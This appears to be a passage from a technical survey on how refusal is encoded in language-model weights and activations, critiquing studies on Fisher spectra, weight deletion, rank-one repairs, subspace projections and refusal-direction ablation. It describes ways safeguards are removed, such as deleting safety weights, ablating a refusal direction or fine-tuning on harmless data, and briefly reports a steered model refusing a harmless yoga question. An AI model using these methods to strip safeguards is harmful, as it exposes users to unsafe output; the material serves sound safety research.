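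"Top direction" here means one direction in each weight matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, so there could be as many as 224 top directions. They might all be parts of one direction across the whole model, or they might be separate. Adding up the 100 by 100 tables of dot products from each matrix would give the whole model's spectrum for these examples, because the dot product of two whole-model gradients is the sum of their dot products in each matrix. This calculation takes little compute and could settle the question.

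The extra safety training also lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the last few became steeper. The biggest change was in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's result to the residual stream. Its top eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold in the science model. If safety training had flattened this matrix a hundredfold too, it would still be about nine times flatter than in the released model.

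### A route from recognised harm to refusal

To explain these results, Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognise harmful content in pretraining, and that alignment training connects that recognition to a refusal. On their account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the last part of this connection but leaves the recognition intact.

They looked for this in the activations with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer to score each possible next token as if the model stopped there. In the aligned model, refusal tokens overtook compliance tokens in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. This fits the earlier finding by Cao and colleagues that fine-tuned models still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

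Next, they copied the residual stream at the first answer position from one model into the other, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal, and copying it in the other direction made the aligned model prefer compliance. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion is too strong. The residual stream after the last layer contains what every earlier layer added, and only a rescaling and the output matrix come after it. Copying it is almost the same as copying the answer, so it would restore nearly everything no matter which layers were damaged. Copying only what the last layer adds would be a fairer test. The effect grew with depth, which suggests that several layers contribute.

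Recovery experiments give better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version aligned on only 256 safety examples, it cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave most of what refusal needs in place. The prefix result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, though, because any model trained on enough text will tend to continue an apology with a refusal. Running the same test on a model without safety training would show how much of the drop comes from that tendency.

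Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a few harmless examples cause the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. After training on these, the released model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Gradient conflict makes the damage worse, but a model can lose its safeguards without much conflict.

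### Similar wording and small samples

Some of this concentration may come from the wording of the refusals. If they all begin "I'm sorry, but I can't", every gradient points towards making those words more likely, even if the decision to refuse involves thousands of directions. Science answers differ from one question to the next, so the gap between 0.491 and 0.271 may partly measure how varied the answers are. Some of the shared gradient could also come from style, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and the released Llama model phrases its own differently.

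The true Fisher matrix is less exposed to this problem, because the gradients of the model's own possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, cancel for any prompt:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

This holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. With a fixed set of recorded answers, the average gradient ḡ doesn't cancel and adds a term ḡḡᵀ to the empirical matrix. Suppose half of each gradient's squared length comes from a component shared by all the examples, and the other half is at right angles to everything else. The top direction then holds about half of the total squared length, whatever the model does with harmful requests.

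*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Labunets measured the stable rank of the gradients, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of g gᵀ divided by the largest. This is the inverse of the top direction's share, so a share of 0.491 corresponds to a stable rank of about 2.0, and a share of 0.271 to about 3.7. Labunets kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and drew the target refusals from a pool of between one and 16 phrases, each with a different first word. The stable rank rose overall as the first words became more varied.

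A short proof shows that the effect starts in the training targets. If each target is a row with a 1 for its first token and 0 everywhere else, the stable rank of the table of targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first token. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common. In a separate experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, and more varied openings again produced less concentrated changes in the activations.

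Wording therefore accounts for some of the concentration, at least in the one-billion-parameter model Labunets used. The experiments covered only the first token of each reply and used gradients with respect to activations, so we can't infer from them how much of the 0.491 in Llama's weights comes from wording. Repeating the measurement by Guo and colleagues with varied refusals would help, as would pairing harmless prompts with one fixed refusal. If the second test also gave a top share near one half, wording would be the likely cause. Subtracting the average gradient before computing the eigenvalues would be easier, since it needs no new data. Nobody seems to have published these controls for weight directions.

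The sample size is also a concern, because 100 examples allow at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. This hardly affects the top share, since 100 unrelated gradients of equal length would give each direction only 1%. The reported shares also leave out eigenvalues 65 to 100, but the top share of 0.491 would still be at least 0.41 if they were included.

The estimated rank of 8 is much less secure. It is the number of normalised eigenvalues above 1/n, where Guo and colleagues describe n as the matrix dimension. If n were 4,096, a count of 8 would be inconsistent with the reported shares, because about 34% of the total lies beyond the fifth eigenvalue, while the next three could hold at most 12% and the 56 below the cutoff little more than 1%. The shares are consistent with a count of 8 if n is 100, the number of examples. The cutoff would then fall as the sample grows, so 10,000 prompts might well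 give a much higher rank.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) also found that the eigenvalues fell sharply, using a somewhat larger sample of 500 examples that included harmless prompts with helpful answers. The answers were presumably more varied than a set of refusals, so wording is a less likely explanation for the drop. But this matrix also measures helpfulness, and it covers only the parameters of a LoRA update. Springer and colleagues also report low-rank safety spectra in the weights.

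### Flat, or only well fitted?

The hundredfold drop after safety training is harder to interpret than the shares, because empirical Fisher values also shrink when a model fits the recorded refusals better. In the one-parameter model of refusal, raising the refusal probability p from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the empirical value a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025. The true Fisher value falls only about fivefold, from 0.25 to 0.0475.

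The problem is worse because Guo and colleagues took the 100 prompts from the dataset they used for safety training. They define the true Fisher matrix in an appendix and call their own version a proxy for it. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical matrix as considerably less useful than the true one for measuring curvature.

The 11.2-fold rise after fine-tuning could also come partly from a worse fit. A model that has started to answer harmful requests gives the recorded refusals a lower probability, which enlarges their gradients. In the one-parameter model, a fall in p from 0.95 to 0.83 raises the empirical value nearly twelvefold. The science model's accuracy on its questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after fine-tuning, so its fit probably worsened less.

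However, a worse fit should enlarge the gradients in every layer, and the middle layers became flatter. Something about the last layers does seem to have changed, even if 11.2 is a poor measure of how much. The measurement also can't show why the first updates did harm, because Guo and colleagues took it after the model had lost much of its refusal. Their fine-tuning took only 25 updates, and computing the matrix after each one would show whether the steepening came before the damage.

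Sampling the answers from the model itself would remove most of the effect of fit. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) does this for mathematical reasoning, using the model's own attempts at problems instead of the correct answers, so the method is practical for language models. Nobody seems to have done this for refusal. A more direct test would move the weights a fixed distance along the top eigenvector, then the same distance along random directions, and count the refusals after each move. Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

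### Counting by deletion and repair

Deletion experiments partly avoid using gradients of recorded answers, but they count rank-one pieces rather than Fisher directions. A Fisher direction for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weight changes. A rank-one piece is a simpler table, made by multiplying one column by one row. A single Fisher direction might need thousands of these pieces, while twenty pieces added together in fixed proportions make just one weight direction.

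In 2024, Wei and colleagues deleted the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat with the highest SNIP scores on refusals, except those that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Deleting 2.4% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to 92%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to 0.51. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 2.4% is about 400,000 weights, each a separate coordinate.

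They got far smaller numbers with their other method. They ran refusals through the model and found the directions that accounted for most of the size of each matrix's output. They did the same for ordinary answers, then removed only the part of the leading refusal directions that lay outside the leading ordinary ones. Removing at most six rank-one pieces per matrix raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. Allowing up to 96 pieces did not weaken refusal further. These were among the best results of a search over many settings. The method worked less well on the 13-billion-parameter model, where edits of up to 120 pieces gave attack success rates of 30% to 41% in four of the five best settings. The fifth reached 91% but clearly reduced accuracy.

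In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026, first posted in 2024) counted whole neurons and attention channels. They argue that safety training teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse, so a small part of the network should be enough. They scored each neuron or channel by how much its activation varied across examples and by the size of its outgoing weights, then deleted those that mattered much more for safety than for general ability.

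In Llama-2-7B-chat, these units made up 1.3% of the total. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), deleting them raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% and lowered average accuracy by about one point. If the deleted units were spread evenly, they would include about 140 of the 11,008 neurons in each MLP. Deleting a neuron removes one column of the down-projection, so each MLP would lose about 140 rank-one pieces.

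If refusal depended only on the parts that these methods find, freezing them should protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples. Even with 67% of all weights frozen, the model answered 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when none were frozen. Li and Kim had more success when they froze their safety units and the top 6% of the units that served both purposes, which cut the rate of highly harmful replies from 16.1% to 7.2%. Freezing all the shared units, about 70% of the model, cut it to 4.5%. Li and Kim's fine-tuning did much less damage even without freezing, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In both studies, protecting refusal required a much larger share of the network than removing it did.

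The repair experiment comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. They first damaged models with harmful fine-tuning, then computed the gradient for a single safety example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. They split this gradient into rank-one pieces for each matrix and applied only the largest k as a correction:

ΔW = −αη Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

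Here η is the learning rate, α scales the correction, and σᵢ is the size of the piece uᵢvᵢᵀ. According to the main text, fewer than 20 pieces were needed, and 20 restored safety to its earlier level. Refusal nearly matched the original at k = 50, according to an appendix. Models began to refuse harmless requests when α rose above 1.2.

The top 20 pieces held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared size in four models, but that is less surprising than it sounds. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one column times one row for each token:

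G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

Here xₜ is the input to the matrix at token t, and δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A conversation of 40 tokens can therefore produce at most 40 pieces, whatever its topic. Zhang and colleagues also compared this gradient with the average over their 256 safety examples, and the leading directions overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the model. But Llama-2-7B-chat generated all the refusals in those examples, so similar wording could again explain part of the overlap.

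The repair is stronger evidence than the spectrum because it changed behaviour. It shows that a correction with few pieces can make a damaged model refuse again, but not that the original refusals used the same directions. Full training on the one example, without limiting the number of pieces, took Qwen-2.5-7B from answering 98.8% of harmful requests to 10.0%, slightly below its original 12.1%. Mistral-7B, another open chat model, ended at 16.4%, well below its original 23.6%. The example may therefore have added a new tendency to refuse as well as undoing the damage.

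The table converts the figures to numbers per weight matrix.

| What the experimenters counted | Number per matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher directions | 1 | 49% of the 64 largest eigenvalues' total |
| Fisher directions | 5 | 66% of the same total |
| Deleted weights | About 400,000 of 16.8 million | Attack success rose from 0 to 92% |
| Removed rank-one pieces | Up to 6 of 4,096 | Attack success rose from 0 to 71% |
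| Deleted neurons | About 140 of 11,008 in an MLP | Attack success rose from 18% to 84% |
| Added rank-one pieces | 20 to 50 of 4,096 | Refusal returned to about its original level |

### Concentration without a measured slope

These results moderately support the claim that refusal is concentrated in the weights. An edit to well under 1% of a matrix's possible rank-one pieces can remove or restore most refusals, and one Fisher direction per matrix accounts for close to half of the measured sensitivity. But the edit changes six pieces in each of 224 matrices, more than 1,300 in total, and no one has mapped the rest of the sensitivity. Similar wording probably inflates the Fisher shares by an unknown amount. Concentration also isn't unique to refusal, since the science task showed it to a lesser degree.

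It remains unproven that refusal is steep, meaning that small steps along a few directions in the weights change it sharply. Deleting a weight or a neuron can be a large step, so the deletion experiments are weak evidence about small ones. The Fisher eigenvalues are supposed to measure the effect of small steps, but they predict the wrong behaviour. If safety training had made refusal a hundred times flatter, fine-tuning would have to move the weights ten times as far to do the same damage. But fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 75.4% for the released Llama model, 59.6% for the aligned model and 85.7% for the version aligned on 256 examples. For Qwen, both aligned versions ended up worse than the released one.

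The 25 updates might have moved the aligned model much further, or along directions that the matrix missed. More simply, the eigenvalues may have mostly reflected how well the model fitted the recorded refusals. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that steepness matters. They used a training method called ASAM, which looks for weights around which the loss is flat. It reduced the aligned Llama model's attack success rate after 100 examples from 59.6% to 42.1%, and the released Qwen model's from 63.6% to 32.7%. But ASAM changes the whole path of training, so the improvement doesn't show that refusal was steep to begin with. To test that, researchers would need to report how far the weights moved along each direction as well as how many refusals disappeared.

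## Whether the sensitive weight directions belong to safety alone

Even if refusal depends on only a few weight directions, the rest of the model's behaviour may depend on them too. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

### Keeping and removing the alignment directions

As candidates they took the leading singular vectors of each model's alignment update, and those of a safety update from training the base model only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers. The first k of these vectors span the candidate subspace and form the columns of Uₖ. Multiplying any other update by

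P = UₖUₖᵀ

keeps the part inside that subspace, and multiplying it by I − P keeps the rest.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Before adding either update to the aligned model, they projected it onto the candidate subspace. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and harm by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they used k singular vectors picked at random from the same alignment update, and k from a random matrix.

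All three kinds of subspace kept about the same share of an update's squared size, and that share grew in proportion to k. Neither maths training nor harmful training had concentrated its updates in the leading alignment directions. But the projected models behaved differently from one another. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B, which started with an accuracy of 0.20 and a harm score of 1.74. "Random" means random singular vectors of the alignment update.

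| Share of directions kept | Maths accuracy, leading | Maths accuracy, random | Harm score, leading | Harm score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Whole update | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

The leading directions aren't specific to safety. The leading quarter produced 36% of the full increase in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. It also produced 40% of the maths gain, compared with 30% for a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions make any update more effective, whether it teaches maths or harm.

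The paper describes the two effects as equal, which is too strong. In Llama-2 the advantage over random directions was much larger for harm. In Llama-3.2 1B it was somewhat larger for maths, and in Qwen-2.5 1.5B it was about the same for both. In the two bigger Qwen models it was somewhat larger for harm, but their total maths gain was only 7 to 11 points, so rounding could change the comparison. The procedure also seems noisy, since discarding a random 1% of directions lowered Llama-2's harm score from 3.41 to 3.13. In some models, these directions may therefore matter modestly more for harm than for maths.

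The researchers ran a more direct test on a mixed dataset of 80% maths and 20% unsafe answers, so that a single update carried both effects. This time they removed the leading alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, harm should have fallen faster than maths accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing the leading directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm at about the same rate. Filtering updates this way would therefore work no better than filtering them at random.

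The pattern held when they projected one layer at a time, and also in a model they aligned with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Scores on MMLU and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, so the projections hadn't broken the models or made them overcautious.

### Overlap between updates

Some other set of directions might still belong to safety alone, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly. For each update they took the smallest set of leading directions that held a chosen share of its squared size. With two such sets, Q₁ and Q₂, containing k₁ and k₂ directions, the overlap is

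‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space would average max(k₁, k₂)/d.

If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should both change the weights within it, in opposite directions. But when the alignment, harmful and maths updates were compared, the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. The harmful and maths updates overlapped most. This could partly be because the researchers started both of those runs from the same aligned model and used the same settings, whereas the companies had aligned the models with other data and methods.

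In the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped far more with the maths update than with the harmful one. A shared starting point doesn't explain this difference, because the maths and harmful runs again started from the same weights. Training length might matter, since the maths run took about 625 steps and the harmful run about 125.

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same overlap measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from a maths dataset and 5,000 from each of two harmful datasets. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This is weak evidence against a single refusal direction, because two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 dimensions have an overlap of 0.99 even if the remaining dimension determines whether the model refuses. They accept that steering along an activation direction can control refusal in a given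 model, but dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

### What the projections could miss

The overlap measure uses only the output side of each weight update. Suppose one update is uvᵀ and another is uwᵀ, with v and w at right angles. The updates are perpendicular as weight directions and respond to different inputs, but their overlap is 1 because both write to the output direction u. An update that changes answers to harmful requests could therefore be perpendicular to one that changes maths answers and still have an overlap of 1 with it. The projection P has the same limitation.

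It also makes the candidate subspaces very large. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 1% of the output directions is 40, but each can combine with any of 4,096 input directions, which gives 163,840 independent weight directions. A few safety-specific directions could easily go unnoticed in a space that large.

Singular vectors also rank directions by how far the weights moved along them, not by how sensitive the model is to changes along them. The two rankings are probably related, since updates of equal size had more effect in the leading directions than in random ones. But a direction that matters only to safety could still rank low.

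The safety updates are also poorly suited to finding safety directions, because the training behind them did little to make the models safe. Llama-2's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat model scored 1.74. The results from the alignment updates therefore deserve more weight. But they too come from fairly small models, rely on a single model to score harm, and use only linear tests, which would miss a curved boundary between safety and other behaviour.

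### Measuring safety relative to everything else

A Fisher-based test would compare two sensitivities of the same direction. Let Fₛ be the safety Fisher and F_g the Fisher matrix computed on general prompts. For a weight direction v, the ratio

ρ(v) = vᵀFₛv / vᵀF_gv

measures how much a small step changes safety behaviour for each unit of change in general behaviour. To find the largest ratio, fix the denominator at 1 and maximise the numerator. The solutions satisfy

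Fₛv = γF_gv

and are called generalised eigenvectors. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that γ equals ρ(v).

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b. Their safety sensitivities are 100 and 1, and their general sensitivities are 200 and 0.01. The stiffest safety direction is a, but its ratio of safety to general sensitivity is only 0.5, while the ratio for b is 100. Moving a by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.5 on harmful prompts and 1.0 on general ones. Moving b by 1 produces the same divergence on harmful prompts but only 0.005 on general ones. Researchers who looked only at the stiffest safety direction would miss b and conclude that safety can't be separated from general behaviour.

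The ratio γ also doesn't depend on the units of the parameters, because rescaling a parameter alters both matrices in the same way. However, a small denominator can easily inflate it. If the general Fisher matrix F_g were estimated from only 100 examples, the ratio would be infinite for many directions that matter to prompts outside the sample. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of F_g keeps the ratio finite, but the experimenter would still have to check the chosen directions on fresh general prompts.

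Nobody seems to have published this test for safety in a language model's weights, though the necessary methods exist. Guo and colleagues computed Fisher matrices for refusals and for science questions in the same released Llama model, but they compared how concentrated the matrices were and didn't check whether their leading directions coincided. With 100 gradients of each kind and the added constant, finding the generalised eigenvectors needs only a 200 by 200 table of dot products. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) uses a similar reduction to find generalised eigenvectors for activations.

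The numerator could also measure behaviour more directly. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a weight change alters the expected safety score of a model's replies. Using this measure would avoid counting a change in wording alone as a change in safety.

The closest existing method comes from Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, who use generalised eigenvectors to limit forgetting during fine-tuning. In place of Fisher matrices, they use C_task and C_pre, which record how strongly the new task and general text activate each input direction of a weight matrix. For an update uvᵀ, the size of u cancels, leaving

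ρ(v) = vᵀC_taskv / vᵀC_prev

The method shrinks training steps along directions where this ratio is low. After ordinary LoRA training on maths, Llama-2-7B's score on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, fell from 16.9 to 1.5. With the method, it was 17.1. Ranking directions by a ratio can therefore help change one skill without losing another. But these matrices measure only how much a layer's output changes, and a large change may not affect the final answer.

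Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, offers simpler methods. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) shrinks individual weights whose Fisher value is high on the data to forget compared with the data to keep. Because it scores weights one at a time, it can't find combinations of weights that are specific to the data to forget only when taken together.

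*CurvDelta* (2026) does use combinations, but it uses only the denominator of the ratio, restricting unlearning to directions with low curvature on the data to keep. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more general ability than using the same number of high-curvature or random directions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) suggests why such directions might exist. Many examples share the components with high average curvature, but a direction that is flat on average can still be steep for a few examples. Refusals might depend partly on directions of this second kind.

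### Does selective deletion show specificity?

The strongest evidence that some weight directions belong to safety alone comes from Wei and colleagues, who removed most refusals from Llama-2-7B-chat by deleting parts of its weights, without any loss on six general tests. They had first excluded whatever lay in the leading directions for ordinary answers. When they skipped that step and removed only the most important safety component from each matrix, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would score roughly 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options and the others about four, so that component was apparently necessary for answering anything at all.

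This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion about the leading directions. The remaining disagreement is about the other directions, which their projections weren't designed to isolate. Wei and colleagues also found less overlap between safety and general ability in the MLPs than in the attention steps, so whether the sensitive directions belong to safety alone may depend on the part of the network.

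Deleting single weights separated the two less cleanly, since it cost about a third of the model's margin over guessing.

The parameters that remain after removing those that also matter for ordinary prompts may serve only part of safety. When Li and colleagues compared safety regions across datasets, one neuron-scoring method gave an overlap of 0.62 in Llama-2-7B-chat, but only 0.16 without the neurons that also mattered for ordinary prompts. The part of the "safety region" that stayed the same across datasets was therefore mostly not specific to safety. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the overlap between the weights that SNIP and Wanda selected correlated with how similar the datasets were in meaning, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77. Some of the selected weights may therefore serve refusals on one subject rather than refusals in general.

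### Does selective repair?

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues restored refusal with a correction of few pieces, but Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, come closer to the relative test. They repair a fine-tuned model with the step

Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H is the curvature of the loss on the data whose performance should stay the same. If Fₛ is the product ggᵀ of a single gradient and H stands in for F_g, then H⁻¹g is exactly the top generalised eigenvector. After repair, three models gave unsafe replies to 3.0%, 1.5% and 0% of harmful requests, with comparable performance on the fine-tuning task. In practice they only approximate H, include some harmful examples in the estimate and adjust only LoRA weights in the attention steps.

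Bach and colleagues also argue that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves largely undisturbed. The correlations between losses before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.77 to 0.995 across harmful examples, and reached at most 0.51 on general data. However, a correlation depends on how much the losses varied before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.995 when the original losses have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.71 when they have a standard deviation of 0.2. Fine-tuning could also stop a model from refusing without changing how harmful texts rank by loss.

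*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) takes the opposite view to Ponkshe and colleagues. It reports that LoRA safety patches make models safer with minimal loss of ability. Its explanation is that the patches use input directions at right angles to those that dominate the original weights. Both papers' measurements could be right, since this one compares input directions and Ponkshe and colleagues compare output directions. However, near-right angles are normal in high dimensions. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space has an expected overlap of 2.4% with a 100-dimensional one.

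*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) enforces a similar separation during safety training by removing the part of each update that lies along the gradients of several general tasks. With ten tasks, this excludes at most ten directions out of billions. If the model keeps its general abilities, that would show that safety training conflicts with those tasks along only a few directions, which is a weaker claim than that safety has directions of its own.

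Repair can work without carefully chosen directions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that shrinking a harmful update restored refusal as effectively as a projection that reduced the update by the same amount.

The evidence therefore favours a difference in degree. The leading safety directions also serve general behaviour, but some of the others affect refusal much more than they affect the abilities tested so far. Safety may not be unusual in this. Li and colleagues cite research that found neurons specific to particular languages. Training those neurons improved the model's performance in one language without harming the others. To show that safety is special, researchers would have to apply the same deletion or ratio test to other narrow behaviours and find a weaker separation.

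## How many directions carry refusal in activations

Refusal looks simpler in the activations than in the weights. In many chat models, experimenters can switch refusal on or off with one activation direction, but the weight edits that removed it involved more than a thousand pieces. Both can be true of the same model because one activation direction corresponds to thousands of weight directions.

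### One activation direction, many weight directions

A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. Suppose training adds to W a single rank-one piece rvᵀ. The output then changes by

(rvᵀ)x = (vᵀx) r

This change always points along r, and v determines which inputs produce it and how strongly. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a single activation direction r therefore corresponds to 4,096 independent weight directions.

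Erasing r from the output amounts to one choice of v, but fine-tuning can use any other. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, subtracting r̂r̂ᵀy from y has the same effect as adding −r̂(Wᵀr̂)ᵀ to W, so v = −Wᵀr̂. Arditi and colleagues use this identity to show that their activation experiment can be reproduced exactly by editing the weights.

The sensitivity spectra of weight space and activation space can also differ. For a single token, the gradient with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the output, and the dot product of two such gradients is (δ₁·δ₂)(x₁·x₂). Suppose 100 harmful prompts share the same δ, but their inputs x are equally long and at right angles to one another. The activation gradients then lie along one direction, while the weight gradients are all perpendicular to one another, so the top Fisher direction in weight space holds only 1% of the total. Real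 inputs overlap, so sensitivity in weight space would be more concentrated than this, but how much more can't be determined from the activation result alone. Conversely, one weight direction can combine many pieces with different r and so move the activations in different directions for different inputs.

### Adding a direction and taking it away

A gap between the average harmful and harmless activations might have no effect on the reply, so Arditi and colleagues tested it by intervening. They computed the gap r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In one experiment they added it to the activations at one layer:

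x → x + r

If the model now refuses harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. In the other experiment they removed it at every layer:

x → x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Removing the component of the activation x = (3, 4) along the direction r̂ = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model then answers harmful requests it used to refuse, its refusals depended on that component.

The chosen direction passed both tests in 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding it made Google's Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Adding the direction moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages. Interventions this large don't show how steeply refusal changes along the direction.

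Models still refused some harmful requests after their refusal direction was removed. On a set of 159 such requests, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% with no system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, answered about three quarters with or without it. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the difference between the two model families. In Llama-2, a system prompt can therefore produce refusals that depend on something other than the removed direction.

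Passing both tests shows that one direction is enough, but other directions might work as well.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for other directions, adjusting a random direction until it passed both tests and its removal left replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Removing the resulting directions had fewer side effects than removing the difference of averages. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the difference of averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7, so even a direction optimised to affect only refusal was not entirely specific to it.

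They then looked for whole regions of working directions. A concept cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no coefficient λ is negative. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. Negative coefficients are excluded because they would push the model away from refusal. In all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found refusal cones of up to five dimensions. But when the researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone, the weakest ones worked much less well in the larger cones. Bigger Qwen models held up better, perhaps because their residual streams have more room. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 numbers per token, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

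A model can have a whole cone of directions that control refusal even if it makes only one decision. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two activation coordinates exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests score 1 on both coordinates, and harmless ones score 0. Removing either coordinate from a harmful request lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either coordinate of a harmless request makes the model refuse. Every direction between the two axes also stops refusal when removed and causes it when added by the same amount, although the model computes only one sum. The direction halfway between them works best, because removing it brings the sum down to 0.

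If the sum had five coordinates instead of two, removing one would take away only a fifth of it. This could explain why large cones contain weak directions, and it fits Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that the vectors on a cone's edge tend to fail first.

Refusal directions can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the component along r unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from the altered activation, so the component along r can change there. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-of-averages direction weakened a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and removing that perpendicular direction weakened the difference-of-averages direction.

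The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, in which removing either of two directions leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, although each new one tended to have less effect than the last. Removing more of them together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and it took four to do better than the single difference of averages. Text added to a prompt could also suppress one of these directions, so they aren't merely artefacts of editing activations.

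Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence supports several independent signals, but these could all feed into one decision, as the two coordinates do in the toy model. The search may also have missed more distinct mechanisms, because the researchers optimised every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference of averages.

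### Recognising harm and declining

One of those signals could be the model's judgement that a request is harmful. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes chat-format tokens after the request. At the end of the request, the harmful prompts that the model answered lay near other harmful prompts, and the harmless prompts that it refused lay near other harmless prompts. At the end of the whole prompt, the answered harmful prompts lay near harmless prompts that the model answered, and the refused harmless prompts lay near harmful prompts that it refused.

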